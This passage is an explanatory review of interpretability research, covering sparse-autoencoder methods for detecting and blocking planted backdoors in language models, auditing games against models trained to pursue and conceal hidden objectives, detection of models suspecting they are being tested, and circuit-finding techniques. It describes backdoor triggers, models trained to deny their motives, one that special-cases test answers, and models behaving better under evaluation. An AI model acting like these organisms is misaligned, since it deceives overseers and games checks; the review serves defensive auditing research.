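Unlike emergent misalignment, which shows up on ordinary questions, a backdoor stays hidden until someone uses its trigger. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) tested whether different backdoors work through the same features. They planted backdoors in six Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Depending on the backdoor, the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests, refuse harmless ones, give unsafe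 advice, mislabel the sentiment of a text, or print "WE ARE WATCHING YOU". In another version, the trigger was a password, and the model refused to help without it.

The researchers found the features by giving the same 100 triggered prompts to the clean model and the backdoored one, then ranking features by the absolute value of Δ_i. This requires both a clean copy of the model and the trigger. In Qwen3-8B, five features were in the top ten for at least two of three backdoors. They then steered with these five features on four backdoors they hadn't used to choose them.

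The table shows the percentage by which steering against a direction reduced the attack success rate. It compares the feature with the best average to a difference in means between triggered and clean prompts from a single backdoor.

| Backdoor | SAE feature | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse harmless requests | 44 | 77 |
| Give unsafe advice to users in one country | 79 | 39 |
| Mislabel sentiment (added by fine-tuning) | 96 | 0 |
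| Mislabel sentiment (added by editing weights) | 42 | 2 |

The feature averages 65, against 30 for the difference in means. But only two of the five features had a better average than the difference in means, and a defender who didn't know the trigger couldn't have tested which features to use. A lower attack success rate also doesn't prove that the model went back to normal, since steering that garbles the answers would stop most of these attacks too.

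Fine-tuning is another reason for caution about the claim that backdoors share a mechanism. Comparing the two models on identical prompts rules out differences in the text, but the backdoored model has also been fine-tuned, so a feature that repeatedly ranks at the top might reflect fine-tuning in general rather than the backdoor. Comparing each backdoored model with one fine-tuned on similar data without a backdoor would help to settle this.

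To detect backdoors, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier on the ten features that had changed most in the jailbreak backdoor, then applied it unchanged to the other backdoors. This is closer to what a defender could do in practice, which is to plant a backdoor in a clean model, learn which features it uses, and watch for those features in a suspect model. Averaged over the six models, the classifier's AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.59 for the difference in means. On the largest model, Qwen3-32B, the difference in means was slightly better. An AUROC of 0.71 is too low for a reliable alarm, and the averages include the jailbreak backdoor that supplied the training data.

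The results were better when the researchers used the features to prevent backdoors. They removed the five shared directions from the model's activations during fine-tuning, so that training on poisoned data couldn't use them. On Qwen3-8B, this cut the jailbreak backdoor's success rate from 95% to 3% and the unsafe-advice backdoor's from 89% to 2%. The method worked less well on refusal backdoors, and on Gemma 3 4B it barely affected unsafe advice (32% to 29%). It can protect a company that fine-tunes a model on data it doesn't fully trust, but it doesn't repair a model that already has a backdoor.

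With the defence, Llama and the Gemma models scored about the same on MMLU as they did after ordinary fine-tuning. The two larger Qwen models scored about 25% with either method, which is what guessing would give, so their results don't show whether the defence preserved their abilities.

The five shared features neither responded strongly to one kind of backdoor nor controlled it reliably. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on examples that linked the year 2027 to Israel, and the model began to favour Israel when answering unrelated questions that mentioned that year. Two other features, both specific to Hebrew text and Israel, did control this bias.

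### Detecting a trigger without controlling it

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied a harmless backdoor in more detail. The developers of Gaperon, a family of English-French models, deliberately included trigger phrases in its training data. The words "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" make the model continue an English text in French, and a different phrase makes it switch to German.

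The researchers trained their own SAEs on the versions with 1 and 8 billion parameters. Because they had no clean model for comparison, they scored each feature by how well it separated the last token of a trigger from tokens in ordinary translation requests and training text. Without the translation requests, a feature for French or for translating would look like a feature for the trigger. This method also requires the auditor to know the trigger.

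In the 8B model, single features could identify the trigger almost perfectly, with F1 scores near 1, but many of them didn't control the output. One feature in the attention part of layer 15 had an F1 of 1.0, yet amplifying it produced French only 1% of the time, and ablating it didn't suppress the switch to French at all.

Features in the residual stream gave much better control. With one SAE at the same layer, ablating the selected features reduced French continuations after the trigger from 82% to 3%, and amplifying one of them made 89% of ordinary English prompts continue in French. For German, ablation reduced the rate from 92% to zero, but amplification had almost no effect. Antoun and colleagues think this is because German made up less than 1% of the training data. An auditor who only amplified features would have missed the ones responsible for the German backdoor.

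About 1% of these SAEs' training examples contained a trigger, an advantage an auditor wouldn't normally have. The researchers also trained SAEs on text without triggers and again found features that made the model write French or German, this time with success rates above 90% for both. But just reconstructing activations with these SAEs disrupted the backdoor. After the trigger, the model wrote French only 16% of the time and never wrote German, so the researchers couldn't test whether the features carried the trigger's effect. They conclude that tracing a trigger still requires examples that contain it.

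### The auditing game

In an auditing game, one group of researchers gives a model a secret problem and others try to find it. Anthropic ran such a game in 2025 with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. It first trained the model on invented documents about an Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. The study supposedly listed 52 odd preferences that all reward models share, such as one for recipes that contain chocolate. Anthropic then trained the model to act on most of these preferences and to deny doing so. To win, an auditor had to discover the motive behind this behaviour, which was to get high scores from reward models by exploiting their known flaws.

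*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that played found the hidden objective. SAEs were among the tools, but their dictionary was trained on data that included the invented documents, which made it more likely to have a feature for that objective.

In Anthropic's later *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, AI agents played the same game and won 13% of the time, or 42% when the researchers pooled the findings of many agents. To win, the agents needed interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that the agents failed when their SAE was trained on a corpus without the invented documents. The paper suggests that the successful SAE may have worked largely as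 a complicated way to search the training data for incriminating text. If so, an auditor who has the data could search it directly.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) got a slightly more hopeful result with a public copy of the game, described in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They gave Llama 3.3 70B the same hidden objective and examined it with Goodfire's SAE, which had not been trained on the invented documents. One of the 20 most active features on a token that marks the start of the model's answers fired whenever the model exploited a supposed preference, for instance by adding needless decimal places or recommending a film. The feature also fired on the invented documents.

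In the original Llama, however, this feature responds mostly to chemistry and other technical text, including some about machine learning. An auditor who relied on its label would probably have skipped it. The researchers already knew the secret when they found the feature, and they aren't sure it would have helped a team that didn't know.

### Fifty-six models with secrets

A single game is weak evidence of how useful a tool is in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues therefore trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russian interests. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The researchers gave the agent one extra tool at a time and repeated each audit 16 times.

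| Tools | Secrets found |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that starts the target's answers for it | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that makes the target write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that gives the target raw text to continue | 58.0% |

None of these tools uses the model's activations. Adding SAE features to ordinary chat helped little for any type of model, but it made a large difference for one of the models that were sceptical of AI laws only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. The agent found that model's secret in 8 of 16 audits with the SAE and 1 of 16 without it. Features for AI governance and regulation had prompted the agent to ask about the subject. With two of the helper-model tools, it found the secret in 15 of 16 audits.

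In another case, the agent didn't use a good clue from the SAE. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answer only for the test cases. The active features included one for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

The SAE's poor results may partly reflect how the researchers used it. The agent saw the features that were most active on 50 general prompts, so a feature tied to a behaviour that appears only in special situations might never have fired. The tool also listed the strongest features in the altered model instead of those that had changed most from the original Llama. Comparing the two models, known as model diffing, might have produced a shorter and more relevant list, though an auditor doesn't always have the original model.

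### Describing activations in sentences

Anthropic's newer tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), describes activations in sentences instead of a list of features. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first writes a short description of an activation, and the second reconstructs the activation from that description alone. As with an SAE, training rewards accurate reconstruction. The trained NLAs recover 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

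Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared NLAs with SAEs on the original auditing game, training both only on general data. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an AI auditor with an NLA found the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing any of the model's training data. Without an NLA, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs didn't reliably help, whether or not the auditor could search the training data. The SAEs had features for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that linked them.

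The NLA had two advantages in this test. First, its two halves began as copies of the altered model, so their weights already contained some knowledge of the invented study. This gave the NLA more information than the SAE had, but it is a strength of the method because a real auditor could do the same. Second, the researchers placed both tools at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. An auditor who didn't know the answer might have chosen a later layer, where NLAs mentioned particular quirks but not reward models.

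The main weakness of NLAs is that their descriptions can contain fabricated details. When the model was writing a couplet about a rabbit, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. Readers can catch this error by checking the text, but a false statement about the model's internal reasoning is much harder to catch. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes in the descriptions and tries to confirm them by other means. The strength of an SAE feature comes from a simple calculation on the activation, which leaves less room for fabrication.

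NLAs also need far more compute to run. They generate about 500 tokens to describe a single activation, so they are impractical for monitoring every token of a long transcript. SAEs and linear probes may still need little enough compute for that task.

### Audits before release

Anthropic used NLAs in its 2026 safety audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, partly to check whether a model suspects it is being tested. A model that suspects this might behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic found signs of this suspicion in 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding, where the model never mentioned it, and on 26% of problems from the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The figure was below 1% for real conversations that users had agreed to share.

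These percentages are more useful for comparison than as absolute rates. The researchers read descriptions of 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response if any description mentioned a test. Reading more tokens would probably have raised all the figures. The method can also miss suspicion that is explicit in the model's output. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail, NLAs detected suspicion less often than it appeared in the output, probably because few of the sampled tokens came from the relevant passage.

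To suppress this suspicion, the auditors of Opus 4.6 used ordinary steering vectors, not SAE features. They subtracted the model's activations on a neutral prompt from its activations on a matching prompt stating that it was being tested, then steered in the opposite direction. In six of the nine safety tests, there was almost no suspicion to remove. In the other three, stronger steering steadily reduced both the suspicion NLAs detected and the suspicion the model put into words.

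SAE features were more useful for checking an explanation that an NLA had suggested. In one test, the auditors asked Opus 4.6 to solve a sum with a calculation tool they had rigged to return 492. The model reported the right answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how features influence one another and the output. Features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model read the problem, and they influenced its final answer more than the feature for the tool's result did.

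## How is a circuit found among features?

The check on Claude Opus 4.6's arithmetic depended on knowing which features influenced one another. A circuit is the set of units and connections that produce a whole behaviour, such as choosing between "is" and "are". Experiments can test a proposed circuit by disabling parts of the model. The model should still show the behaviour if you disable everything outside the circuit, and lose that behaviour if you disable the circuit itself.

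Researchers built early circuits from neurons, whole MLP layers, or attention heads, which are the parallel units inside an attention layer. Many of these parts do several things at once. For example, GPT-2 small has four attention heads that help it complete "After Mary and John arrived, John gave the keys to" with "Mary" by making "John" less likely. These heads carry two signals, the name to avoid and its position in the sentence, which a diagram of whole heads doesn't show separately. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) separated the signals better by using directions within the heads than by assigning each head to one signal.

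In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) used SAE features as the units instead. They trained their own SAEs for Pythia-70M and used Gemma Scope for Gemma 2 2B.

### From paired prompts to a circuit

Their method has five steps:

1. Choose a behaviour and a number m that measures it. For agreement between subject and verb, m can be log P("are") − log P("is").
2. Write pairs of prompts that differ only in the relevant detail, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers".
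3. Run the model on both prompts, and use the SAEs to rewrite its activations as features and errors.
4. Estimate how much m would change on the original prompt if a feature took its strength from the other prompt. This is the feature's indirect effect.
5. Average the estimates over all pairs and keep the features whose effect exceeds a threshold in either direction. Then select the connections between them in the same way.

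After step 3, every feature's strength at every token is a node in a graph, and so is every reconstruction error. As in steering, keeping the errors means the model behaves normally until someone edits a node.

Error nodes also show how much of a behaviour the dictionary misses, but each one is a whole vector that nobody can interpret. In the first version of their paper, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) report that errors account for between 1% and 17% of the variance in Pythia-70M's activations, depending on the layer.

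### Estimating a feature's effect

Let a be a feature's strength on the original prompt and a′ its strength on the other prompt. The exact indirect effect is

IE = m(original prompt, with a changed to a′) − m(original prompt)

Measuring each feature's effect takes a separate run of the model. The SAEs for Pythia-70M have more than 600,000 features. Most are inactive on any given prompt, but testing each active feature at every token would still be slow.

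Attribution patching is a shortcut that estimates all the effects together:

IE ≈ (∂m/∂a) × (a′ − a)

The gradient ∂m/∂a is the rate at which the metric changes when the feature's strength rises slightly. Multiplying it by the full change in strength assumes that this rate stays constant. The method needs only one run on each prompt and one backward pass, which computes all the gradients.

The estimate fails when a feature's effect levels off. Suppose the metric m rises with the feature's strength a until a reaches 1, then stays constant, so m = min(a, 1). If the feature has strength 4, ablating it lowers m from 1 to 0, a true effect of −1. But the gradient at strength 4 is zero, so attribution patching gives 0 × (0 − 4) = 0, and the circuit omits the feature.

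Integrated gradients reduce this problem by averaging the gradient over N points between the two strengths:

IE ≈ (average of ∂m/∂a at the N points) × (a′ − a)

Marks and colleagues used ten points. In the example, these are 0, 0.4, 0.8, ..., 3.6. The gradient is 1 at the first three and zero at the other seven, so the average gradient is 0.3 and the estimate is 0.3 × (0 − 4) = −1.2, close to the true −1. On real prompts, attribution patching was mostly accurate but underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients were much better there, so the researchers used them for their main experiments, despite the extra computation.

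Even exact effects can be misleading if two features are redundant. If m = min(a + b, 1), where a and b are the features' strengths and both equal 1, ablating either feature leaves m unchanged, but ablating both lowers it from 1 to 0. A method that scores features individually would discard both.

For a connection, the estimate multiplies two gradients. The effect of an earlier node u through a later node d is about

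(∂m/∂d) × (∂d/∂u) × (u′ − u)

Some of this influence from one residual-stream layer to the next passes through the attention and MLP nodes between them. The method subtracts that part to avoid counting it twice. Transcoder graphs instead replace the MLP itself.

### Faithfulness and completeness

To test a circuit C, researchers replace every node outside it with the node's average value over the dataset. They compare the resulting metric m(C) with m(M), from the full model M, and m(∅), from the model with every node replaced:

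faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Completeness uses the same formula for the rest of the model, M∖C, with the circuit's own nodes replaced by their averages:

completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a lower completeness score is better. If m is 4 for the full model, 1 with every node replaced, and 3 for the circuit alone, faithfulness is 2/3. If m is 1.3 when only the circuit's nodes are replaced, completeness is 0.1.

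Replacing activations with their average values removes information specific to one prompt but keeps information that all the prompts share. In the agreement task, this removes information about whether the subject is singular but may still keep the information that a verb comes next. A faithful circuit therefore explains how the model predicts the verb's form, but not how it predicts that a verb comes next.

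The scores also test only the choice of nodes, not the explanation of what those nodes do. A stricter test, causal scrubbing, swaps in activations from other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), which trains models to have few connections, reports that its circuits don't fully pass this test. It still uses average values rather than activations copied from a paired prompt, because copying made good scores easier to get but produced less complete circuits.

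### Singular and plural verbs

Marks and colleagues tested their method on four kinds of sentence, from simple ones such as "The parents are" to ones with a clause between subject and verb, such as "The athlete that the managers like does". They found circuits on one set of sentence pairs and tested them on another. For comparison, they built circuits from neurons, which they define as single coordinates of an activation.

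| Model | Feature nodes needed for most of the behaviour | Neurons needed for half |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | about 100 | about 1,500 |
| Gemma 2 2B | about 500 | about 50,000 |

The scores ignore the first third of each circuit, because early features respond to particular words and the test sentences used different words.

The comparison with neuron circuits isn't entirely fair, because feature circuits can include error nodes, each of which holds far more information than a neuron. Removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely disrupted the model and limited how faithful any circuit could be. Removing only those in the attention and MLP layers did less harm. The features therefore couldn't reproduce the behaviour well without the parts of the activations that the SAEs failed to capture.

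Completeness gives better evidence for the features. Ablating only a few nodes from the feature circuit eliminated the model's ability to choose the right verb, while doing so with neurons required ablating hundreds in Pythia and thousands in Gemma. Every error node was left in place during the feature ablation, and although these nodes help to keep the model working, they couldn't make up for the loss of the main features.

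The gap also depends on which neurons and which estimate researchers use. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly perfect scores on the same task in Llama 3.1 8B with only about 200 neurons from inside the MLP layers.

Feature circuits are easier to interpret than neuron circuits. In the 2024 version of their paper, Marks and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to rate the interpretability of features and neurons from 0 to 100. Random neurons averaged 32.6 and random features 52.8. The 30 features with the largest effects in a subject-verb agreement circuit averaged 62.3, while the top neurons for the same task averaged 30.2.

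The researchers also examined circuits for sentences such as "The girls that the teacher sees have". Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. Others detect the end of the relative clause, where the model needs to recover the subject's number. Gemma also has features that stay active throughout a noun phrase to track its number. In Pythia, this circuit shares over 85% of its features with the one for phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars", so the model handles the two structures similarly.

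The researchers chose versions of the circuits small enough to label by hand, with 86 nodes for Pythia and 223 for Gemma. Both had a faithfulness of only 0.21, meaning they account for about a fifth of the behaviour.

The method can also start without a chosen behaviour. Marks and colleagues grouped text by what happened inside Pythia when it predicted the next token, then computed circuits for thousands of groups. One group consisted of numbered sequences. Its circuit contained general features for counting upwards and narrower ones for patterns such as "Step 3 ... Step", where 4 comes next. The examples are informative, but the researchers haven't evaluated the thousands of circuits systematically.

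Later methods estimate the effects differently. *RelP* (2025) replaces ordinary gradients with a calculation that treats the model's nonlinear steps as linear for each input. On the agreement task, it found more faithful neuron circuits than integrated gradients did. It also found more faithful feature circuits when the circuits left out attention and MLP errors. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) instead fits a sparse linear model to predict the output from the features. On a test of grammatical acceptability, 82.2% of its coefficients were below 0.01, and five features dominated. Some of this concentration arises because the method penalises large coefficients. The method also tests connections by deleting them from the linear model, which doesn't show that deleting them from the language model would have the same effect.

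### SHIFT

If a person can understand the features in a classifier's circuit, they should be able to correct the classifier by removing the features it shouldn't use. Marks and colleagues call this method SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming) and tried it on Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies.

They trained a linear probe to tell professors from nurses, but every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman. The probe could therefore get perfect training results by detecting gender. The test data had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. SHIFT works as follows:

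1. Find the circuit that the classifier uses on its training data.
2. Read example texts for each feature and decide whether the feature is relevant to the person's profession.
3. Ablate the irrelevant features.
4. Optionally, retrain the probe on the same biased data with those features still ablated.

The researchers judged 55 of the 67 features in the Pythia circuit irrelevant. For Gemma, they removed 43 of 46. The table shows accuracy on the balanced test data and, in brackets, the lowest accuracy among the four groups, one of which is male nurses.

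| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% (24.4%) | 67.7% (18.2%) |
| Ablate random features | 61.8% (24.4%) | 67.3% (18.0%) |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% (67.7%) | 90.2% (86.7%) |
| SHIFT | 88.5% (76.0%) | 76.0% (50.0%) |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% (89.0%) | 95.0% (92.9%) |
| Ablate neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5% (41.5%) | 65.1% (5.6%) |
| Ablate features chosen with balanced labels | 88.5% (62.9%) | 80.8% (56.7%) |
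| Train on balanced data | 93.0% (91.9%) | 95.0% (93.1%) |

The original Pythia classifier was better at predicting gender (87.4%) than profession. SHIFT reduced its gender accuracy to 54.0%, close to chance, and retraining didn't bring the bias back. With retraining, SHIFT did about as well as a classifier trained on balanced data.

The researchers couldn't run SHIFT with neurons because they could hardly interpret any of them. When they used balanced labels to pick neurons automatically, the neurons most involved in detecting gender were also useful for detecting profession.

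The concept bottleneck is the strongest alternative to SHIFT that doesn't use balanced labels. It gives the classifier only the similarity between a biography and each of 20 keywords, such as "hospital" and "tenure". On Gemma, it did much better than SHIFT without retraining and a little worse than SHIFT with retraining. It needs someone to list the relevant concepts in advance, whereas SHIFT lets a person discover the irrelevant ones by inspecting features.

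*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* argues that the task is too easy to show that SAEs are useful. Ablating only the ten features from Pythia's embedding layer, where each token's vector depends only on that token, gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% for the worst group. Deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the training data, then training a probe on layer 1, gave 93.7% overall and 89.2% for the worst group. That matches SHIFT with retraining and needs no SAE, but accuracy fell to 86.5% with a probe on layer 4, the layer SHIFT used.

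SHIFT doesn't require anyone to suspect gender in advance, as deleting gendered words does. But once someone has found the problem by looking at the features, deleting the words is an easier fix. SHIFT would be more valuable for an unwanted concept with no list of telltale words. The same critique suggests using it to make reward models less sycophantic or to improve a deception probe.

### Removal tests in SAEBench

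In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) turned SHIFT into two automatic tests and ran them, along with six others, on more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. The two SHIFT tests ablate a fixed number of features, usually 20. Ablation is a more demanding test than steering because it removes a concept only if the ablated features include nearly all of those that represent it. Steering only a few of those features can be enough to change a behaviour.

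Spurious correlation removal starts with a biased probe. It ablates the features that contribute most to detecting the unwanted property and doesn't retrain the probe. As *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) explains, the score is 1 if this recovers all the accuracy lost to the bias and 0 if it recovers none:

score = (accuracy after ablation − biased accuracy) / (unbiased accuracy − biased accuracy)

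For the SHIFT results without retraining, the formula gives (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86, for Pythia and only 0.30 for Gemma. Unlike SHIFT, the benchmark uses labels for the unwanted property to choose the features, so it doesn't test whether a person can recognise those features.

Targeted probe perturbation checks whether different concepts use different features. It trains a probe for each of several classes and ablates the features that matter most to one class. The score is the accuracy lost by that class's probe minus the average accuracy lost by the others. If the "nurse" probe loses 30 points and the other probes lose 5 on average, the score for that class is 25 points.

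Matryoshka SAEs, which learn general and specific features together in a nested dictionary, did best on both tests at the usual levels of sparsity. On spurious correlation removal, most other designs got worse as their dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that larger dictionaries split a concept among more features, so any 20 cover less of it. The larger dictionaries did worse even when the researchers ablated more features.

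This is useful for choosing an SAE, but it doesn't establish that SAEs are the best tool for removing concepts. Simpler baselines beat them on several of the benchmark's tasks. Matryoshka SAEs also lost their advantage on spurious correlation removal in Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents the concepts poorly. The best SAE can also differ between the two removal tests, since targeted probe perturbation scores were highest at an L0 above 400 and spurious correlation removal scores were not.

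According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), each removal test uses only two datasets. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue that benchmarks based on language models are generally too noisy to show whether a new SAE design is an improvement.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller and colleagues created the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) as a common test for interpretability methods, which researchers had mostly evaluated with different tasks and measures. It has one track for finding circuits and another for finding where a model represents a particular variable.

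The circuit track compares ways of selecting ordinary components and connections rather than SAE features, but these include the estimates that feature circuits rely on. A method has to propose circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, so that it can't win because someone picked a convenient threshold. Each method gets two scores. The circuit performance ratio is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size. The circuit-model distance is the area between that curve and a faithfulness of 1, so zero is best.

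The next table shows results for selecting connections. The first column comes from a model the researchers trained to use a known circuit, so they could check directly whether a method found the right connections. The other two columns show circuit-model distance on identifying who receives something and on answering difficult school science questions.

| Method | Known circuit (AUROC) | Recipient task, Gemma 2 2B (distance) | Science questions, Llama 3.1 8B (distance) |
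|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients, as in sparse feature circuits | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.37 |

Integrated gradients therefore aren't always worth the extra computation. Measuring each connection's effect exactly didn't guarantee a good circuit either, and scored only 0.28 on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer examples because this method is slow, which may partly explain the low score. They also point out that effects measured one at a time may not predict what happens when many connections change together.

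The causal-variable track does test SAEs. It starts with a hypothesis about the steps a model takes. For a multiple-choice question, the model might first work out the position of the right answer and then look up the letter at that position. To test whether certain features hold the position, researchers copy those features' values from a question where the right answer is third into one where it is first. If the hypothesis is correct and the features do hold the position, the model should now give the letter at the third position.

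The researchers trained one mask to choose the best features for each variable from the public Gemma Scope and Llama Scope SAEs, and another to choose the best plain coordinates of the activation. They also tested distributed alignment search, which uses examples of the variable to learn new directions for it. The table shows how often the swap produced the predicted answer, averaged over layers.

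| Variable | Model | Learned directions | Plain coordinates | SAE features | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the answer (science questions) | Gemma 2 2B | 76% | 63% | 54% | 43% |
| Position of the answer (science questions) | Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 69% | 55% | 47% |
| Country of a city | Gemma 2 2B | 57% | 53% | 49% | 49% |
| Continent of a city | Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 68% | 64% | 53% |
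| Carrying a one in addition | Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 47% | 38% | 35% |

SAE features were worse than plain coordinates in all five cases. The masks for both used the same kind of supervision, so less help in choosing features doesn't explain the SAE's disadvantage. Comparing only each method's best layer narrows some of the gaps but rarely puts the SAE ahead. The benchmark doesn't establish the cause. Some of the relevant information may be in the reconstruction error, or the SAE may mix the variable with others.

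These results are compatible with the agreement experiments, which measured how few units could account for a behaviour. MIB tests whether the units can be used to change one variable without changing the others, which is closer to what someone needs to edit a model's reasoning precisely.

Methods for both tracks are still improving. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants found better circuits by combining several methods and by filtering out components with unstable effects. On the causal variable track, methods that used nonlinear functions during training improved results substantially.

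## How does an attribution graph trace a single answer?

An attribution graph describes how a model arrived at one token after one prompt. It estimates how much each active feature influenced later features and, through them, that token. Marks and colleagues instead average over many pairs of prompts, so their circuits describe a general behaviour such as subject-verb agreement. Most attribution graphs use transcoders instead of SAEs, because SAE features don't make the MLP layers between them any easier to trace.

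### Why MLP layers are an obstacle

Suppose features A and B both feed an MLP neuron that outputs max(0, A + B − 1), where A and B are their strengths. If B is 0, raising A from 0 to 1 has no effect. If B is 1, the same change raises the neuron's output from 0 to 1. A's influence depends on B, so no single number describes the connection. In a real model, an SAE feature usually involves very many neurons, each with its own nonlinear step.

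Gradients and ablations can still measure how much one feature influences another on a particular prompt. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explain why this isn't enough with an imagined feature for Polish surnames. An experiment might show that this feature activated another feature after the MLP on one prompt. You still wouldn't know whether a feature for English surnames would do the same, or whether the Polish feature always does. Averaging over many prompts gives a more general answer but loses what happened on each one.

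A transcoder avoids the problem by imitating the whole MLP layer with sparse features. It uses the same encoder and decoder equations as an SAE, with the MLP's input as x, but training minimises

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where TC(x) is the transcoder's output, so the target is the MLP's output instead of x itself. The encoder still has a nonlinear step, but it acts on each feature separately, after adding up the feature's inputs. Between one feature's output and the next feature's input, the residual stream only adds vectors. At a single token, leaving attention aside, feature i in an earlier layer therefore contributes

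z_i × (d_i · e_j)

to the input of feature j in a later layer, where d_i is the decoder direction of i and e_j is the encoder pattern of j. The strength z_i depends on the prompt, but the product in brackets depends only on the weights. If d_i = (0.6, 0.8) and e_j = (1, 0.5), the product is 1, so feature i contributes 3 whenever its strength is 3.

These fixed weights can show what a feature does without any example texts. Dunefsky and colleagues compared the encoder pattern of one feature in GPT-2 small with the vector for every token in the vocabulary. The best matches included "kowski", "owsky" and "chenko", which suggests a feature for mainly Polish surnames. Transcoder features seem about as easy to interpret as SAE features. In a blind comparison of 50 random features of each kind from Pythia-410M, the researchers could interpret 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features.

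An attribution graph for a single prompt is much easier to read than a map of all the fixed weights because it includes only the active features. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found large weights between features that were never active together. These connections probably have no effect in practice, and the single-prompt graph leaves most of them out.

### Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders

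Dunefsky and colleagues trained a separate transcoder for each MLP layer. Ameisen and colleagues, at Anthropic, instead used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read from one layer but help to imitate the MLPs of that layer and all later ones. The imitated output of the MLP in layer ℓ is

ŷ_ℓ = Σ W_dec^(k→ℓ) z_k, summed over layers k from 1 to ℓ

A cross-layer transcoder makes graphs shorter than per-layer transcoders do, because models often strengthen the same concept in one layer after another. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, while the cross-layer transcoder reduced them to features in the first layer. In the paper's capital-city analogy, the average path from prompt to answer fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

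The shorter paths in a cross-layer graph can leave out real steps. The per-layer graph showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer graph can't show. If the original model works this way, the cross-layer graph is wrong about the mechanism. Cross-layer transcoders also have many more weights than per-layer transcoders with the same number of features. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one would take about 210 hours on an H100 GPU for Gemma 2 2B and 3,844 hours for the 9B model.

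### Building the graph

Once the transcoders exist, tracing an answer takes six steps:

1. Replace every MLP with its transcoder. Researchers call the result a replacement model.
2. At each layer and token, add the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's imitation. The output now matches the original model's exactly, but only on this prompt.
3. Freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, and the factors that rescale the residual stream. Both keep the values they had on this prompt.
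4. Calculate the direct influence of each node on every later one. The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors from step 2 and the possible next tokens.
5. Prune the nodes and connections that matter least to the answer.
6. Label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

The influence of a feature s on a later node t in step 4 is

A_(s→t) = a_s × w_(s→t)

where a_s is the strength of s and w_(s→t) is a fixed weight for this prompt. The weight comes from following the feature's output through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads to the input of t:

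w_(s→t) = Σ d_(s,ℓ)ᵀ J_ℓ e_t

The sum runs over the layers ℓ that s writes to before t reads. The vector d_(s,ℓ) is the decoder direction of s for layer ℓ, and e_t is the encoder pattern of t. The matrix J_ℓ describes how the frozen model carries a vector from layer ℓ to the point where t reads. Without freezing, J_ℓ would change with the feature activations.

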